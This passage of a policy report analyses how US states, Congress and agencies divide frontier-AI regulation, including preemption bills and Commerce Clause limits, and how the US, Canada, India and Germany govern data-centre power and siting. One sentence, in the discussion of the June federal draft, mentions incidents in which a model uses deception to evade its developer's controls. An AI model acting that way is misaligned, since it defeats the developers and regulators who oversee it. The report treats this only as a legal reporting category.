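| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney General | Attorney General, with an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General |

A developer can obey all three laws at once. If it reports an incident within 72 hours, it also meets California's ordinary deadline. The Illinois audit costs money, but neither California nor New York forbids a company to commission one. Having three laws instead of one therefore adds only some duplicate paperwork for companies with revenues above $500 million. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the think tank CSIS, regulators abroad are also settling on published safety frameworks, so much of that paperwork would exist anyway.

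A more serious weakness is that the states can do little to make the documents informative. Bullock points to Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its risk practices only in cursory, general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them, and the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. New York's Department of Financial Services has some power to make rules, but it is an odd agency for the job and may face constitutional objections if it regulates Californian software companies closely.

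### How the Dormant Commerce Clause works

The Supreme Court has long held that Congress's power over interstate commerce limits the states even where Congress has not legislated. Lawyers call this implied limit the Dormant Commerce Clause. A developer could use it to challenge SB 53 without waiting for a new federal statute.

A court first asks whether the state law discriminates, meaning it favours local businesses over competitors from elsewhere. Discriminatory laws almost always fail. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a New Jersey law that closed the state's landfills to most out-of-state waste. A state can save a discriminatory law only by showing that it has no other way to achieve a legitimate local aim. Maine did this in 1986, defending a ban on imported baitfish that might have carried parasites into its waters.

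If the law treats everyone alike, the court applies a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). The challenger must show that the burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. In *Pike*, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state so that the boxes would carry Arizona's name, although the company already packed them across the border in California. The grower won because a new packing plant would have cost about $200,000 and the only benefit was to the reputation of Arizona fruit.

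Some older cases also suggested that a state may not control business conducted wholly outside its borders. The pork industry relied on that idea in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in cramped pens. The state raises almost none of the pork it eats, so farmers elsewhere bore nearly all the cost. The justices unanimously held that the law was not invalid merely because it changed what farmers did in other states.

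The justices split over *Pike*. Five dismissed the industry's claim, three because they thought judges cannot weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral views and two because the producers had not shown a substantial burden. The four dissenters would have let the claim go ahead. *Ross* is a good precedent for state regulators, but a less secure one than the result suggests, because six of the nine justices kept the balancing test and five (the dissenters and Justice Barrett) thought the burden on pork producers was substantial.

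SB 53 should pass easily. Its thresholds apply regardless of where a company is based, and since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, the state has burdened its own industry most. The law's effects on developers elsewhere are no worse in kind than those the justices accepted in *Ross*. A laboratory that trained its models in Tennessee and offered nothing to Californians would have a better argument against the law, because California would be regulating conduct with no connection to the state.

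Under the *Pike* test, SB 53's burden is that developers must write documents and send reports. The law does not require them to change any training run, whereas pork producers had to rebuild barns. The benefit is early information about risks to life. A judge is very unlikely to find the burden clearly excessive relative to that benefit.

Free-speech law is probably the greater threat. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social-media companies report on how they handle hate speech and disinformation. A developer could argue that making it publish a safety framework likewise forces it to give an opinion on a disputed subject. A duty to report the theft of a model would be easier to defend, since the developer would only have to state a fact.

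The Commerce Clause question becomes harder if a state regulates training itself, because the burden would reach the developer's customers in every state. That burden would be greater if two states demanded incompatible changes. Judges would then have to weigh a large national burden against a large but uncertain benefit, and *Ross* gives little guidance on how to do so.

### The case for a single national rule

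Frazier's argument that only the national government should regulate frontier development also rests on democratic grounds. If California sets the rules for training, people in Ohio receive a model shaped by legislators they did not elect. The members of Congress behind a June 2026 draft made a related point about safety. Their article, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), says that "[p]rotections that depend on your zip code are not enough."

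*Ross* counts against Frazier's constitutional claim, because the justices noted that many ordinary state laws, such as those on securities, pollution and product liability, change what people do in other states. The democratic objection is also weak against SB 53 in particular. Ohioans lose nothing when California makes a developer publish its safety framework, and they can read it too. The national scope of a subject is a reason for Congress to legislate, but it doesn't explain why states should do nothing until Congress acts.

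Bullock argues, more practically, that if frontier AI turns out to threaten national security within a few years, the serious regulatory work will fall to the federal government, which has far more staff, money and expertise than any state. The capacity to do that work takes years to build, so Congress should start now. The Commerce Department could, for example, license auditors, set minimum standards for their work and remove those who approve companies without proper scrutiny. Illinois is not equipped to do any of this for out-of-state technology companies.

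This is a strong argument for a federal law but a much weaker one for abolishing state laws. Bullock himself opposes broad preemption. States have so far passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, and a federal bargain struck in 2026 might stay in place long after newer models had made it outdated.

The case for a single national rule looks strongest for decisions that fifty states cannot sensibly make separately, such as whether a developer may release a model or continue a training run. It is weakest for disclosure, which is most of what the three states now require.

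### Federal attempts to displace state law

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The ban covered any law that would "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy. The bill included no federal safety rules to replace the blocked state laws. Supporters in the Senate tried a five-year version, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

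President Trump then signed an executive order targeting state AI laws on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot displace state law by itself, since only the Constitution, a treaty, a federal statute or a valid rule made under one can. Trump therefore used the order to act indirectly. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome, and attached a condition to some federal broadband money. He also directed White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would replace state rules with a national framework.

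The order barred the advisers from recommending that Congress displace lawful state rules on child safety, on data centres and other computing infrastructure (apart from generally applicable permitting reforms), or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the proposal, so the task force can still sue over such laws. But the administration, though hostile to state AI regulation, was not asking Congress to take away the states' authority over data centres or purchasing.

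In Colorado, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a 2024 state law that required developers and users of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending to guard against discrimination. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by pushing companies to treat people differently by race and sex. Colorado's legislature replaced the law with a milder one, SB 189, which removed the suit's original target. The dispute has little bearing on SB 53, which does not regulate bias or tell developers what their models should produce. But it suggests that a lawsuit can put pressure on a legislature well before a judge rules.

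In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress bar states from regulating AI development, which the administration regarded as inherently interstate and tied to national security. States could still enforce their general criminal and consumer laws, zone AI infrastructure and control their own use of AI. The White House also advised against creating a new federal AI regulator. Together, these recommendations would have overridden the three frontier laws and left no obvious agency to take over the oversight they provided.

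Within three months the administration was acting more like a regulator. On 12 June, after a security vulnerability came to light, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to forbid Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock explains that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public entirely. The federal government had shown that it could stop a model without a frontier-safety statute, but only by using powers designed for other purposes and without due process for the company.

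### What the June draft would have displaced

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It was the first serious attempt to trade preemption for federal safety rules. The draft would require large developers to publish frameworks, report incidents to CAISI and hire licensed auditors. In return, it would impose a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

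The reach of the June draft depends largely on the word "specifically". Some federal statutes displace every state law "relating to" a subject, which covers almost anything connected with it. The federal anti-spam law is much narrower and displaces only state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email. Bullock places the June draft between the two and expects courts to look at what a state law does as well as what it says.

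The Supreme Court took that approach in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding to the rules for slaughterhouses, so California banned the sale of meat from pigs too sick or injured to walk. The justices unanimously held that the sales ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses. By the same logic, a state could not get around the June draft by banning the sale of models trained in a way it disliked.

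The draft also defines "development" broadly, to include training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Bullock thinks the clause would almost certainly preempt the three frontier laws, Colorado's SB 189, a California law on training data and a Texas law against building systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. DLA Piper expected state rules for companion chatbots to survive, because the draft exempts laws on how companies offer or use a finished product. Bullock is less sure, because a company might have to retrain its model to meet some of those rules. Both may be right about different laws. A company can tell users that they are talking to a machine without retraining its model, but it might need to retrain the model to comply with a ban on certain kinds of conversation.

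The same test roughly indicates how the draft would affect local control of data centres. A county could still refuse a building permit because of noise or water use, since it would be applying a general law. But if it granted the permit on condition that nobody trained a model above 10²⁶ operations in the building, the draft would probably preempt that condition as a regulation of AI development.

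The draft would also have given developers up to a year after enactment to retain an auditor. If preemption began on enactment, Illinois would have lost its audit requirement up to a year before the federal one took effect. The federal audit and transparency duties would have expired after three years, as would preemption unless Congress renewed it. Preemption does not normally repeal a state statute, so California could probably have enforced SB 53 again once preemption ended.

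The draft would also have left a gap in coverage for the full three years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it covered only frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue, while the states apply their lighter duties at any revenue. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell could have trained a frontier model without being subject to federal or state rules. The draft also left out one type of incident that the state laws include, in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls, and preemption would have prevented states from restoring it. The draft's definition of an incident was broader in another respect, because it did not require actual harm.

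Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. According to a release on Capitol Releases, the two had narrowed the preemption clause during seven weeks of consultation. The narrower clause still displaced the Californian, New York and Illinois laws but expressly protected state laws on child safety and some other subjects. This is close to what Bullock had called a reasonable compromise, in which Congress replaces state rules on catastrophic risk with federal ones.

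In September, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would make the same exchange on stronger terms. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and displace state AI laws.

### The proposals in December 2026

By December the leading proposals had dropped preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a report in the newsletter Transformer, counts three serious frontier bills in Congress, none of which would displace stronger state laws. Each bill would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. A fourth proposal, which Anthropic had been circulating to legislators until Politico published it in October, would still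 displace state law.

| Proposal | Main federal powers | Floor or ceiling | Could state duties lapse before federal ones begin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Revised FRONTIER Act** (Trahan) | Independent evaluation; power to block models; no binding safety standards | Floor | No |
| **MONITOR Act** (Schiff) | Approval before release; independent evaluation | Floor | No |
| **SAFE AI Act**, draft (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies; binding standards; emergency orders | Floor | No; states would cover an 18-month wait |
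| **Anthropic's draft** | Independent evaluation; blocking only by court order | Ceiling for frontier-safety laws | Yes, if preemption took effect on enactment |

The revised FRONTIER Act places the fewest requirements on developers. Trahan kept the basic structure of the July bill but dropped its preemption of stricter state rules. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, possibly because of this change, although the two are still talking. He had wanted preemption for months before Trahan agreed to it, and Republican votes for federal safety rules may be harder to find without it.

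Senator Adam Schiff of California announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a true licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as effectively a formal version of what the Trump administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before internal use and before release. CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

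Its weak point is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. A floor makes that delay less dangerous because California, New York and Illinois would go on collecting frameworks and incident reports in the meantime. A ceiling with the same timetable could leave developers with no frontier-specific duties for a year and a half. The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, which may cover part of the gap, but a president can drop such a demand more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

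The SAFE draft is also the only one of the three bills with a sponsor from each party. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling". Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Preemption decides which legislature is in charge, which is evidently why some Republicans dislike it and others want it.

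Anthropic's draft would displace state laws on frontier safety but not those on child safety and some other subjects. Unlike the July FRONTIER Act, it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The remaining federal power to block a model would be hard to use. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to seek an order from a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or to independent evaluators and would have to consider the harm a block would cause the developer and its users. Commerce could not set standards for the evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, and only Congress could respond if the risks grew.

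This proposal has the firmest limit on the states and the least flexible federal regulator of the four. Anthropic has since conceded that its preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

A federal floor can also leave disputes over which state laws count as "stronger". A 72-hour reporting deadline is plainly stronger than a 15-day one, but a state requirement to put the safety framework in a different format is neither stronger nor weaker. Federal medical-privacy rules have a similar clause that preserves "more stringent" state laws, and applying it means comparing federal and state rules provision by provision.

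A federal minimum can also become a maximum if state and federal orders conflict. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a federal safety standard for car restraints overrode a state-law claim, even though Congress had said the standard did not exempt manufacturers from such claims. But in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court let a patient sue over a drug label that the federal regulator had approved. The problem would be most acute under the MONITOR Act. If Commerce approved a model and California then ordered the developer to withdraw it, the developer would cite *Geier* and California would cite *Wyeth*. Congress could avoid much of the argument by stating that federal approval sets only a minimum.

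Clear wording in a federal law would also help the states, because Congress may authorise state laws that would otherwise violate the Dormant Commerce Clause. The Supreme Court requires such permission to be unmistakable, so a general statement that states may do more might not be enough. An explicit clause allowing states to regulate frontier training would largely end challenges on that ground.

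None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will expire. Democrats will control the next Congress, but they will still need President Trump's signature, and his administration has asked since 2025 for a federal standard that bars states from setting stricter rules. Preemption could easily return as a condition of a deal.

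The states are meanwhile moving beyond disclosure. On 7 December California lawmakers introduced a package that would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, set safety standards and require plans for shutting down unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The patchwork argument is much stronger against this package than against SB 53, because the package would change what developers may build. If the moratorium covered only research done in California, the state would be on firm constitutional ground, but a company could move the work to Texas. If it covered every model offered to Californians, moving would not help the company, and a court would have to decide how far *Ross*, a case about pork, applies to software. Anthropic's draft, in its leaked form, would almost certainly block such a moratorium, while the three bills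 now before Congress would let California attempt one.

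## Electricity: who decides whether a data centre gets power

A developer that left California to escape a state AI law would need a grid connection wherever it went. Getting one for a large data centre can take years. Engineers must check whether the lines can carry the extra load, companies must generate the power, and regulators must decide who pays for new equipment. National and state authorities split these decisions in the United States and India. Canadian provinces make nearly all of them, while in Germany federal law governs them almost entirely.

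The four countries also differ greatly in data centre capacity. *Data centres in Canada*, by Williams, Hulecki and colleagues, puts live capacity at 40.6 gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 megawatts) in the United States in early 2026 and 1.4 GW in Canada in September 2025. Germany had about 3 GW in 2025, according to the industry association Bitkom, and India's government counted about 1.5 GW. The counting methods differ and the totals include ordinary cloud computing, so they are only a rough guide to how much frontier training each country could host.

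### How American law divides a single request

Under the Federal Power Act, whose main electricity provisions date from 1935, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the power. The states regulate retail sales to the customers who use the power, and they decide where companies may build power plants. Most American power lines belong to two large interconnected networks, so electricity on a high-voltage line usually counts as interstate even when the plant and the data centre are in the same state.

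A developer that wants 300 megawatts for a site in Ohio first asks the local utility for retail service. The state utilities commission approves the price and contract terms, and the utility generally has a legal duty to serve customers in its territory. The utility and PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states, then study whether the transmission lines can carry the load. If they find that new lines are needed, federally regulated rates determine how utilities share the cost, and the state decides how much of it each class of retail customer pays.

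A state can set demanding terms for supplying data centres with power. AEP Ohio, the utility that serves the Columbus area, stopped taking new data-centre requests in 2023 because its lines were nearly full. In July 2025 the state commission approved terms that require large data centres to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW, so many of the earlier ones had probably been speculative.

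It is less clear who in the PJM region can refuse a data centre on the grounds that there are too few power plants. PJM's independent market monitor asked FERC to establish that PJM could turn away large customers it could not serve reliably. FERC denied the complaint without settling the question. FERC found the complaint procedurally inadequate but agreed that it raised "very important issues", according to NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM LL Complaint* (2026), a summary from New York's grid reliability council. RTO Insider reports that FERC was already considering those issues in other cases.

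### The Energy Department's proposal and FERC's six orders

On 23 October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to take over more of this process. The secretary can propose a rule but cannot make the commission adopt it. Wright's proposal would have created standard federal procedures for connecting any customer of 20 megawatts or more directly to interstate transmission lines, and would have required the customer to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades it caused.

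According to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, the department's legal argument was that connecting a large customer is an essential part of transmission service, though it acknowledged that FERC had historically left such connections to others. State regulators objected because a federal rule on connections would apply to customers whose rates they set.

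FERC chose a narrower course on 18 June 2026. It sent a separate order to each of the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction, telling them to justify their existing rules for large loads or propose better ones. The orders define a large load as a new customer with peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at a single site, connected at more than 69 kilovolts.

In its order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC claimed exclusive authority over the study that comes before a connection, but not over the connection itself. The study determines which transmission lines need upgrades, and the cost of those upgrades enters rates that FERC regulates. FERC accepted that states would continue to regulate the terms of retail sales, which companies can make them, and siting and construction.

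FERC issued separate orders partly because the regions work differently. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains, already offered 90-day studies for large customers that brought their own generation, while PJM had not yet proposed rules for large loads in general. FERC also wanted to move quickly, and orders of this type require each operator to respond within 60 days. Commissioner Judy Chang also hoped the narrower approach would "assuage concerns raised by our state colleagues."

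The regional approach does not cover areas without a regional grid operator, including most of the Southeast, although FERC kept the national proceeding open in case it wants to act there. White & Case also questions whether comments gathered for a national rule are enough evidence against an individual operator. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to fix the problems (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

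### Why FERC rejected most of PJM's plan

PJM had the most urgent problem. It expected peak demand to rise by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, 30 GW of it from data centres. In July 2026 its auction for future generating capacity fell 6.831 GW short of what the region needed for reliable supply.

On 13 August PJM proposed a way to connect data centres before there were enough power plants to serve them. According to POWER Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*, a new large load could start operating without bringing new generating capacity. But in a shortage, PJM could cut any of that load's demand not covered by new capacity before calling on existing customers that had agreed to reduce theirs. The rule would have applied to loads entering service after 1 June 2027.

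FERC rejected most of PJM's large load interconnection plan on 9 October. It found that the plan's curtailment rules intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The commission objected that the plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed" (quoted in Gayed, 2026, *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*). The decision left the question largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

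The decision still allows data centres to be made interruptible. Ohio, for example, could order its own utilities to cut them off first. In June, FERC had told operators to create transmission services for customers willing to limit their use of the grid. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* describes similar services that FERC had ordered in December 2025 for data centres built beside power plants in PJM. In those arrangements, a utility accepts the limit as a term of its transmission service. PJM had instead tried to impose a single disconnection sequence on retail customers in 13 states.

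FERC did accept PJM's 50-megawatt definition and a central registry of large loads, as the Troutman Energy Report notes.

### The November filings

Five grid operators answered the June orders with tariff proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed to study power plants and large loads together. Others concentrated on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and making costs easier to see (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

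PJM's filing would cut grid connection study times from 24 months to 12 (Miller, 2026, *PJM plan would cut grid connection study time in half*). That is still at least four times the 60 to 90 days that FERC had suggested for studying a large load, although PJM's process would also cover new power plants. PJM (2026) also wants to apply financial and readiness requirements earlier so that speculative projects drop out.

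A second PJM filing proposes requiring large computing sites to stay connected during routine transmission disturbances, because their sudden disconnection endangers other customers. On 22 July 2026, after one such disturbance, data centres drawing nearly 3.9 GW switched to their own generators without warning. PJM (2026) calls this the largest such transfer in its history and says it had effects across the entire eastern network.

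### Texas

The main Texas grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), serves about 90 percent of the state's demand and has few links to other networks. Power sold within it does not count as interstate, so FERC does not regulate its wholesale market or most of its transmission. The June orders therefore do not apply to ERCOT, and the Texas legislature could directly impose the kind of rule that PJM could not.

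Texas regulates large electricity customers under Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025. A customer with demand of 75 megawatts or more must show that it controls its site, pay at least $100,000 for the initial study, and disclose any similar request elsewhere in the state that might lead it to withdraw this one. Large loads connected after 2025 must have equipment that allows the utility to cut them off in an emergency. The state's Public Utility Commission can also reject, or set conditions on, a deal in which a data centre takes power directly from an existing plant.

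Some federal electricity law applies in Texas, including mandatory reliability standards that FERC enforces. FERC (2026) has instructed NERC, the organisation that writes those standards, to submit initial standards for certain large loads by 31 December 2026, with criteria for identifying the sites that must register. A Texan data centre could therefore soon have federal duties about how it operates on the grid, though the state would still decide whether to connect it.

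### Canada: the provinces allocate the power

Section 92A of the Constitution Act, 1867, added in 1982, gives each province exclusive power to make laws about sites and facilities for generating electricity in the province. Provincial powers over local works and property cover most distribution and retail sales. Parliament keeps authority over nuclear power and lines that cross provincial or national borders. British Columbia and Quebec each regulate electricity and also own the company that generates and delivers most of it in the province.

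The four provinces with the most developed rules have chosen different ways to ration power.

| | Who decides | Size limits | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **British Columbia** | BC Hydro, under a process the province set up | 400 MW in total over two years from February 2026; 145 MW per project | Developers compete for a share |
| **Alberta** | Alberta Electric System Operator (AESO) | 1,200 MW in the first phase, all allocated; special rules from 75 MW | New projects bring their own generation |
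| **Ontario** | Independent Electricity System Operator assesses; the government can add conditions by regulation | Assessment above 10 MW | Developer pays connection costs |
| **Quebec** | Energy minister, then Hydro-Québec | Minister's permission from 5 MW | Proposed price of about 13 cents per kWh, roughly double the usual rate |

British Columbia's power limit restricts frontier training, although the rule does not refer to it. A project capped at 145 megawatts could probably train a model of GPT-4's generation, but the largest AI site in the world draws about seven times as much for its computing hardware alone. The province's entire allocation for two years would power less than half of that site. A developer could avoid the cap by generating its own electricity, and Williams and colleagues mention projects that generate power behind the utility's meter.

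Alberta is trying to attract large sites. The law firm Lawson Lundell estimates that the province has over 90 percent of Canada's planned data-centre capacity. The first 1,200 megawatts allocated by the Alberta Electric System Operator (AESO) nearly equal all the data-centre capacity operating in Canada in 2025. For later projects, a regulation dated 9 June 2026 gives priority to data centres "tethered" to new, expanded or underused power plants or storage that at least match their demand. Until that supply is running, these projects cannot draw more power than it provides.

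A project that does not yet meet the tethering requirement can get temporary "bridged" access for up to three years. AESO may suspend that access, and when supply is short it may cut power to large and bridged data centres first. PJM proposed a similar arrangement two months later, but it failed because it extended into retail service and PJM is a regional operator under federal jurisdiction. Alberta did not have this problem because one provincial government regulates the power plants, the lines and the customers.

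Since 2023, Hydro-Québec has needed permission from a Quebec minister to supply new projects of 5 megawatts or more, which makes each allocation openly political. The minister weighs grid capacity against economic, social and environmental effects. Ontario's assessment is more technical but can take more than 12 months, which may be longer than it takes to build the data centre. The province's 2025 law on data-centre connections, Bill 40, leaves most of the substance to later regulations.

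The federal government affects these choices mainly through environmental rules. Its agreement with Alberta, signed on 27 November 2025, suspends the federal Clean Electricity Regulations in the province and encourages a larger power supply for data centres there. The agreement does not give Ottawa a say in who gets a connection.

### India: national law, state companies

India's Electricity Act of 2003, which Parliament passed under its concurrent power, sets the framework, but state institutions make most of the decisions about individual customers. A data centre normally applies to the local distribution company, which the state government usually owns, though Mumbai and Delhi have private ones. The company must supply anyone in its area who applies and pays, within a period set by the act and the state electricity commission. It can delay supply while it builds new lines, but it cannot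 reject an applicant because of the kind of business the applicant runs.

Under the act's open-access rules, a customer needing more than 1 megawatt may buy power from another supplier instead of that company and pay to use the public lines. National rules made in 2022 lowered the threshold to 100 kilowatts for renewable power. State commissions set much of the cost of switching and can make it uneconomic by setting a high surcharge, which replaces what large users would otherwise have paid to subsidise power for farms and households.

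Since 2022, consumers of 50 megawatts or more have had the alternative of applying for a direct connection to the interstate transmission system. They apply to the Central Transmission Utility, a national government company, under rules from the central electricity commission. The state distribution company then has much less control over the project, although the developer still needs land, water and local permits from state authorities.

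State governments have so far used electricity policy mostly to attract data centres. Maharashtra and Uttar Pradesh, for example, offer them exemptions from electricity duty, a state tax on power use. A state competing for investment has little reason to add conditions that its neighbours do not impose.

In October 2025, the power ministry published a draft amendment to the national act that would let several distribution companies share one network and compete for customers. It would also let a state commission, after consulting the state government, release distribution companies from their duty to supply customers that qualify for open access. A data centre would then have more choice of supplier, but in some states it might lose its guaranteed supplier. State commissions would still apply the amended act.

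### Germany: federal rules for local networks

In Germany, a data centre asks the company that runs the nearest suitable network for a connection. That company is usually one of more than 800 regional and municipal distribution operators, but the largest sites may connect directly to the transmission grid, which is run by four companies. The federal Energy Industry Act requires all these operators to offer connections on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. An operator can refuse only if it shows that the connection is impossible or unreasonable for technical, operational or economic reasons, and must explain the refusal in writing.

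The developer can challenge a refusal before the Federal Network Agency. For network operators with fewer than 100,000 customers in a single Land, the regulator is in principle a Land authority, but it applies the same federal act. Local governments often own the networks. The city of Frankfurt controls the utility Mainova, and the Land of Berlin owns Stromnetz Berlin. Even as owners, they cannot lawfully refuse to connect a data centre just because they would prefer a factory.

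A shortage of capacity gives grid operators more discretion. In Frankfurt, Germany's largest data-centre hub, developers face waits into the 2030s for big new connections. Grid operators traditionally served applicants in the order they applied, which rewarded companies that applied early for projects they might never build. Stromnetz Berlin now collects large requests over a set period and divides the available capacity among them. In 2026 Germany's four transmission operators began ranking large projects by how advanced they are, based on factors such as secured land and progress with permits.

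Germany adds duties that apply once a data centre is running. The Energy Efficiency Act, as passed in 2023, covers sites with a connected load of 300 kilowatts or more. If a data centre opens in July 2026 or later, its cooling and other overheads may add no more than 20 percent to the electricity its computers use, starting two years after it opens. New sites must also reuse part of their waste heat, starting at 10 percent. From 2027, data centres must run entirely on renewable electricity on an accounting basis.

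These duties do not determine who gets a connection, and the maximum fine of €100,000 is trivial for a frontier developer. The governing coalition also agreed in 2025 to cut the act back to what EU law requires. The act helps oversight more by providing information, because operators must report to a federal register every year.

### What the authorities learn about the customer

Electricity authorities collect a lot of information about data centres, mostly to forecast demand and protect the grid. The table lists the main items and shows whether any condition depends on what the computers do.

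| | What it learns | Condition tied to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| **PJM's registry** | Location, start date, peak demand, planned growth, backup generators, matching new capacity | No |
| **Texas utilities and ERCOT** | Control of the site, backup generators, similar requests elsewhere in the state | No |
| **BC Hydro** | Size, location, type of data centre, expected local benefits | Only a separate share of power for AI |
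| **AESO (Alberta)** | Site control, permits, financing, electrical behaviour | No |
| **Ontario's system operator** | Size, location, electrical design | No |
| **Quebec's energy minister** | Size, purpose, economic and environmental effects | No |
| **Indian distribution companies** | Location, contracted demand, voltage | No |
| **German federal efficiency register** | Operator, address, electricity use, efficiency, waste heat | No |

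American grid companies may soon receive much more detail about large sites' electricity use. The June orders direct them to require customers to provide, at their own expense, hourly forecasts, live measurements, and equipment for disconnecting the site remotely. An engineer could then see a site's demand change from moment to moment, though that is weak evidence of what it is computing.

British Columbia comes closest to setting an AI-specific condition for getting electricity. In October 2025, the provincial government announced a bidding process that reserved 300 of the 400 megawatts for AI and 100 for other data centres, so BC Hydro has to ask which type each project is. The distinction serves industrial policy, and bidders do not have to say how large a model they will train or whether anyone will test it for dangerous abilities.

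None of the other authorities asks even that much about AI as a condition of supply. The name on the electricity contract may also not be the AI developer's. Crusoe developed the large campus in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses, and Oracle leases it. A register of electricity customers could list such a site accurately without naming the company that trains models there.

The information also goes to energy officials. PJM's plan gave state regulators, utilities, the market monitor and FERC access to its registry, subject to confidentiality rules, and promised the public only combined figures. It did not give access to the federal AI evaluators at CAISI. A national AI regulator would need either a legal right to see such records or a rule requiring developers to report the same facts to it directly.

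Provinces could ask more of data centres, because British Columbia has already refused customers electricity based on what they compute. In December 2022 it suspended new connections for cryptocurrency mining for 18 months. Conifex, a timber company that wanted to mine cryptocurrency, challenged the order, and the province's Supreme Court upheld it in 2024. The government had acted because mining used a lot of power and created few jobs, so the court did not have to decide whether a province may withhold electricity because a computation is dangerous.

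## Land and permits: who decides where data centres go

A data centre with a promised grid connection still needs a site and permission to build on it. A county board, town council or planning office usually grants that permission. Its officials have never had to think about AI models, and they judge a data centre much as they would a warehouse or cement works.

### Four ways to refuse a data centre

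Zoning divides land into districts and sets the uses allowed in each. Where data centres are allowed "by right", the local authority must approve any plan that meets its written standards. Where they are a conditional use, officials hold a hearing and may refuse the project or attach conditions. A council can therefore gain the power to refuse data centres, without banning them, by changing them from a by-right use to a conditional one.

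Environmental review is a study that an agency must finish before deciding on a permit. It rarely blocks a project by itself, but it takes time and gives opponents a public record to use in court. Water permits limit how much a site may draw from a river or aquifer and what it may discharge. Developers can often meet these limits more easily with closed-loop cooling, which needs less water but usually more electricity.

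Withdrawing a tax incentive can send a developer elsewhere, even though the project would still be legal. Servers make up most of the cost of an AI data centre and wear out or become outdated within several years, so an exemption from sales tax on them can be worth far more than the land.

| | Canada | United States | Germany | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zoning and building permits** | Municipalities, under provincial law | Cities, towns and counties, under state law | Municipalities plan under federal law; local or Land offices issue permits | State agencies and local bodies, under state law |
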